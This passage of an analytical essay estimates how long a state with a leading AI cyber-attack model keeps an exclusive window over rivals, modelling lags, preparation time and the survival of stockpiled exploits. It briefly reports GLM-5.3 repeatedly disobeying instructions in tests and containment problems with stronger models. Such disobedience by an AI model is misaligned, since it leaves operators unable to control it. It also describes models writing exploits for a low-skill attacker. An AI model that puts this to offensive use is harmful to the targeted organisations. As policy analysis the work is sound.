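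If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing their most capable hacking models, outside testers would see the public lag grow every month while Chinese agencies kept using improving models in private. In the formula, the rival's private lead would rise by as much as the public lag, so the exclusive window would stay the same. A longer measured lag therefore means a longer exclusive window only if the rival is still publishing its best models.

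### Preparing an operation

States do not publish how long they spend preparing, but some known operations took longer to prepare than the measured lags. The Russian hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months. Russian intelligence had broken into the American software company SolarWinds by September 2019, and customers began receiving the infected update in March 2020. These operations were unusually ambitious, and a simple phishing campaign takes only days to prepare.

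Writing the exploit is a small part of such work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group, called BUSBY in the study. Once the group had found a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. It finished almost a third within a week, but one in ten took more than 90 days.

GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits in two days or less. Cutting the time to build an exploit from 22 days to two would shorten a six-month preparation by only about a ninth. Agents would save far more time if they also mapped the network, collected passwords and moved between machines, as they did in the attack on Taiwan's government.

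Speed also has drawbacks for an attacker. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), a study of Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, Lennart Maschmeyer argued that hackers who gain in speed, intensity or control tend to lose in the other two, so a rushed operation is more likely to have a weak effect or spread beyond its target. AI could ease this trade-off by doing careful work faster. But GLM-5.3 repeatedly disobeyed instructions in Irregular's tests, and Mills reports containment problems that suggest stronger models do not automatically give their operators more control.

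A state can also do most of the preparation before the model exists. If its hackers already have a foothold in a network and lack only one exploit, a new model might supply it within days, and the state could use almost the whole lead. A state that starts from nothing when the model arrives may not be ready before rivals catch up.

The formula ends the leader's advantage when the rival has the capability, although the rival also needs time to prepare. If both states take equally long to prepare, their first operations will be as far apart as their first use of the models, so preparation delays the leader's advantage without shortening it. Counting until the rival's first operation suits a comparison of who can attack first, while the formula's shorter count suits a planner who wants to act before the rival learns from its own model what has become possible.

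### Three illustrations

The cases below, in months, are illustrations of how the terms combine. They are not forecasts.

| Term | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public lag | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Leader's private lead | + 1.5 | + 2 | + 6 |
| Rival's private lead | − 2.5 | − 1.5 | − 0.5 |
| Time to operations | − 6 | − 3 | − 1 |
| Exclusive window | None (− 3) | 2.5 | 11.5 |

The assumptions in the short case are all plausible. It combines the low end of UK AISI's range for the public lag, Anthropic's private lead with Mythos Preview, the longest private lead Z.ai is likely to have had, and a preparation time like those in the Ukraine and SolarWinds attacks. The rival would have the capability three months before the leader's first operation. In the middle case, the leader has done some of the preparation beforehand and gets two and a half months of exclusive advantage.

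The long case requires much more. The leader must keep its model private for half a year and already have access to its targets, and the rival must publish almost immediately. The first two terms add up to 13 months, so the rival must also need more than a year to develop the capability on its own. If it could do so in nine months, counted to the release of its model, those two terms could total at most nine months, and the window would shrink to seven and a half months. Theft of the weights could end the window within weeks.

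The long case exceeds the short one by 14.5 months. The public lag, the term researchers have measured best, accounts for only three of those months, the leader's private lead for four and a half, and the time to operations for five. Better benchmarks would therefore narrow the estimate less than knowing what the leading companies have in private and how well prepared their government is to use it.

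### Why the same lag can matter more

A few months are worth more when models are improving quickly. With a doubling time of T months, the earlier formula for time horizons implies that a leader L months ahead can handle tasks longer than the rival's by a factor of

2^(L/T).

The table applies this to the low and high ends of the measured public lag. The doubling times come from the Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder and from AISI, which also estimated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks.

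| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Ratio at a four-month lag | Ratio at a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. A model 2.8 times as capable could do 45-minute tasks at the same success rate.

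For a fixed lag, halving the doubling time squares the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. A four-month lag means a ratio of 1.4 if capability doubles every eight months, 2 if every four, and 4 if every two. To keep that ratio constant, the follower's lag would have to shrink in proportion to the doubling time.

Open-weight models' lag has shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. If we take the midpoint of each range and AISI's estimate of the doubling time from around the same period, the ratio rose from 2 to about 2.3. So open-weight models would have fallen slightly further behind in capability even though the lag in months shrank.

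That result is fragile because it depends on the doubling time assumed for 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the eight months as an upper bound, and the later estimate of 4.7 months covers the period since late 2024, which includes the 2025 comparisons. If capability was already doubling every 4.7 months in 2025, the ratio fell from about 3.3 to 2.3, and open-weight models caught up by both measures. AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the choice of period matters more than the choice of models.

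Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. A one-off jump would make the formula misleading, because the actual ratio would depend on whether the rival had made the same jump yet.

A ratio of 2.8 matters for targets that require an attack too long for the rival's model but short enough for the leader's. It does not mean that the leader can break into 2.8 times as many systems. The rival may also be able to make up for a shorter horizon by giving its model a larger token budget. In the Lyptus study, a budget five times as large lengthened one model's horizon by a factor of 3.4, which is more than any ratio in the table, though a weaker model might not gain as much.

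### Do stockpiled exploits outlast the lead?

A state could use its exclusive window to find zero-days and save them for later. Whether that works depends on how long the flaws stay secret after a rival gets a similar model.

Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders typically found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the stockpile within a year and 0.87% within 90 days. None of the characteristics the researchers examined, such as the type of flaw or platform, reliably predicted a short or long life.

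Other figures are much lower. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from third parties lasted 1.4 years on average. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. Brown was speaking from experience and offered no dataset. His figure may be lower because Exodus sells exploits for governments to use, and using an exploit can expose it sooner.

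If the risk of losing an exploit is constant and its average life is M, the share of a stockpile that survives for a time t is

S = e^(−t/M).

Ablon and Bogart also used a model of this kind. With M at 6.9 years, it predicts that a quarter of the exploits are gone after two years, which is somewhat later than in the data, so it slightly overstates how long exploits last in the early period. The last two rows of the table use illustrative multiples, with AI making flaws come to light ten or 30 times as fast as in the BUSBY data.

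| Average life of an exploit | Left after 5 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (BUSBY) | 94% | 87% |
| 1.4 years (bought exploits) | 74% | 49% |
| 1 year (Brown) | 66% | 37% |
| 8.3 months (ten times as fast) | 55% | 23% |
| 2.8 months (30 times as fast) | 16% | 1% |

At the historical rates, most of a stockpile would survive a five-month lead. Discovery would have to be more than 11 times as fast for half of the stockpile to disappear in that time.

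A state may lose exclusive use of an exploit without knowing it, because an exploit that a rival has secretly rediscovered still works. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND data are few and perhaps unusual, and that they record when flaws became public. They therefore cannot show how often an adversary found the same flaw and kept quiet.

Using an exploit also shortens its life, because every attack risks showing defenders what to fix. Max Smeets, who studies military cyber operations, argued in *A Matter of Time* (2018) that cyberweapons are transitory because they do harm only while the target still has the weakness they rely on. His claim is compatible with the RAND figures if a carefully guarded exploit can last for years and a widely used one for weeks. A state that draws freely on its stockpile will therefore lose some of it.

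Attackers can keep their access to a network after the exploit that got them in stops working. The SolarWinds intruders kept their access to some victims for months before a security company exposed them in December 2020. For espionage, the most lasting gain from a period of exclusive advantage may be hidden access to the rival's networks, which would remain after the rival had matched the model and its software makers had fixed the original flaws.

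### When both sides search everything

The old rates probably will not last. Ablon and Bogart suggest that few outsiders found BUSBY's flaws because private exploit developers and public researchers look for different flaws and use different methods. AI models weaken both explanations because rivals can use similar models, trained on similar data, to search the same popular programs.

*Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attacker's arsenal as the flaws the attacker has found minus those that defenders have also found. When both sides search only a little of the code, they rarely find the same flaws, which favours the attacker. Fuzzing did little to change this because it takes a lot of work to set up for each program. AI can search almost all the code, and in the extreme case defenders find every flaw and the arsenal is empty.

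Put as a formula, suppose that a body of software contains N flaws, that the attacker finds each with probability a, and that the defender independently finds each with probability d. The attacker is left with

arsenal = N × a × (1 − d).

If an attacker and a defender each find 5% of 1,000 flaws, the attacker has about 48 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 250 if each finds half, then falls to 90 at 90% and to ten at 99%. So as both sides get better at searching, the attacker's stock of flaws the defender has missed first grows and then shrinks. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and that stock will be smaller at every stage.

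Nobody knows where real software is on this path. GLM-5.3 found an unknown flaw in Firefox after Mozilla had spent months searching with a stronger model, so even well-maintained programs had not been fully searched. In other software, a flaw may remain after it is found. Ablon and Bogart call flaws "immortal" if they are in products whose makers no longer issue updates. Other flaws disappear from the latest version when programmers rewrite the code but can still be exploited in older versions. Both kinds can stay useful for years after every model has found them, although they are not exclusive to anyone.

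A leading country that gives its best model to defenders also gives up part of its own stock of exploitable flaws, because the defenders find and patch them. American agencies may have been holding some of the flaws that Project Glasswing's participants found. The patches protect the leader's own systems and those of its rivals.

### Uren and the Five Eyes on a vanishing lead

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict the capability to benign users. He argues that governments should plan for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer.

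Uren's best evidence is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker knew so little about hiding his identity that he edited his own CV on the server he used for the attacks. OALABS Research, which examined his files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and let Claude research the targets, write the exploits and collect the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine, could now do the same job.

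Against ordinary companies, then, there may be no meaningful period of exclusive advantage left. Uren's case grew stronger two months later, when GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level at exploiting known flaws. But a state seeking an advantage over another state wants to break into targets that an unskilled hacker with an older model cannot. The evidence that rivals catch up quickly is much weaker for long attacks against well-defended networks. And, as UK AISI stresses, even a few months give defenders time to prepare.

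### What could widen the lead

Those who expect a longer advantage point to how the leading companies use their models before anyone else has them. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI does most of the research that improves AI, and only the leading company and a few officials see how fast it is advancing. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post in the newsletter AI Futures Notes, warns that a large gap between internal and public models would leave society less able to understand and respond. Such a gap would also give one state a lead that public benchmarks would not show.

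There are early signs of this kind of acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude wrote the large majority of the code Anthropic added to its production software. The company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

When the leader is speeding up, measured lags understate how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose a leader five months ahead starts to progress one and a half times as fast as before, while its rival keeps to the old pace. After a year, the leader has made 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made 12. The rival would need another 11 months to reach the leader's present level. But a study comparing release dates would report a lag of only about seven months, because that is how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level.

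The example leaves out the rival's response. Chinese developers can also use AI for research, including open-weight models and whatever they can get from American ones. Faster coding also does not speed up everything a lab does. If both sides accelerate equally, the lag in months gets shorter. For the lead to grow, the acceleration has to depend on something the rival lacks, such as a private model or much more computing power.

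Computing power helps directly in attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a UK AISI study of seven models on two of its cyber ranges, found no plateau in performance as the computing budget grew. But each further gain requires multiplying the budget again, so the American advantage in chips mainly lets the United States attack more targets at once.

### Access, intelligence and planning

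A third view is that model rank matters less than either side assumes. Ablon and Bogart concluded, years before these models existed, that a serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. If so, a lack of exploits never held the great powers back. An agency still has to know which machine holds the information it wants, get near it, stay unnoticed, and decide what effect is worth the risk of exposure. TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, a security company's blog post written from the defender's side, says that Mythos is very good at finding bugs but that people fixate on the technology's most dramatic part and overlook what matters in operations.

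The arithmetic above supports this view, since time to operations affected the window more than the public lag did. The view is weakest in treating exploit-writing as the only thing models do. Finding the right machine and staying unnoticed are partly technical work, and agents have begun to do some of it.

For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen tested how far 18 American and Chinese models could get in attacking a realistic corporate network. It scored them from the network's own logs, so a model could not earn points by claiming success. All but one got in. Four gained full control of the domain, the system that manages a company's accounts and machines, and another four moved from one machine to others. In the original round of testing, only one model could carry out every stage of an attack by itself, and Claude Mythos ranked first.

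Booz Allen concludes from this that the United States must urgently create and sustain "overmatch", a military term for superiority that an opponent cannot match. The firm earns nearly all its revenue from the US government and sells it cyber services, so it stands to profit if the government agrees. Other tests have shown that its emphasis on the harness and tools around a model is technically sound, but these are also things that a contractor can build and a model developer might not.

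Its results only partly fit the call for overmatch. One model was clearly ahead, so rank still seemed to matter for a complete attack. But 17 of the 18 could break in, so a state could hardly expect to monopolise the earlier stages. Anyone relying on a superior model for the later stages would have to act before rivals caught up, and how much time they had to do so would depend heavily on preparation. If agents also take over much of the preparation, the quality of a state's models will affect both how long it needs to get ready and how long it stays ahead.
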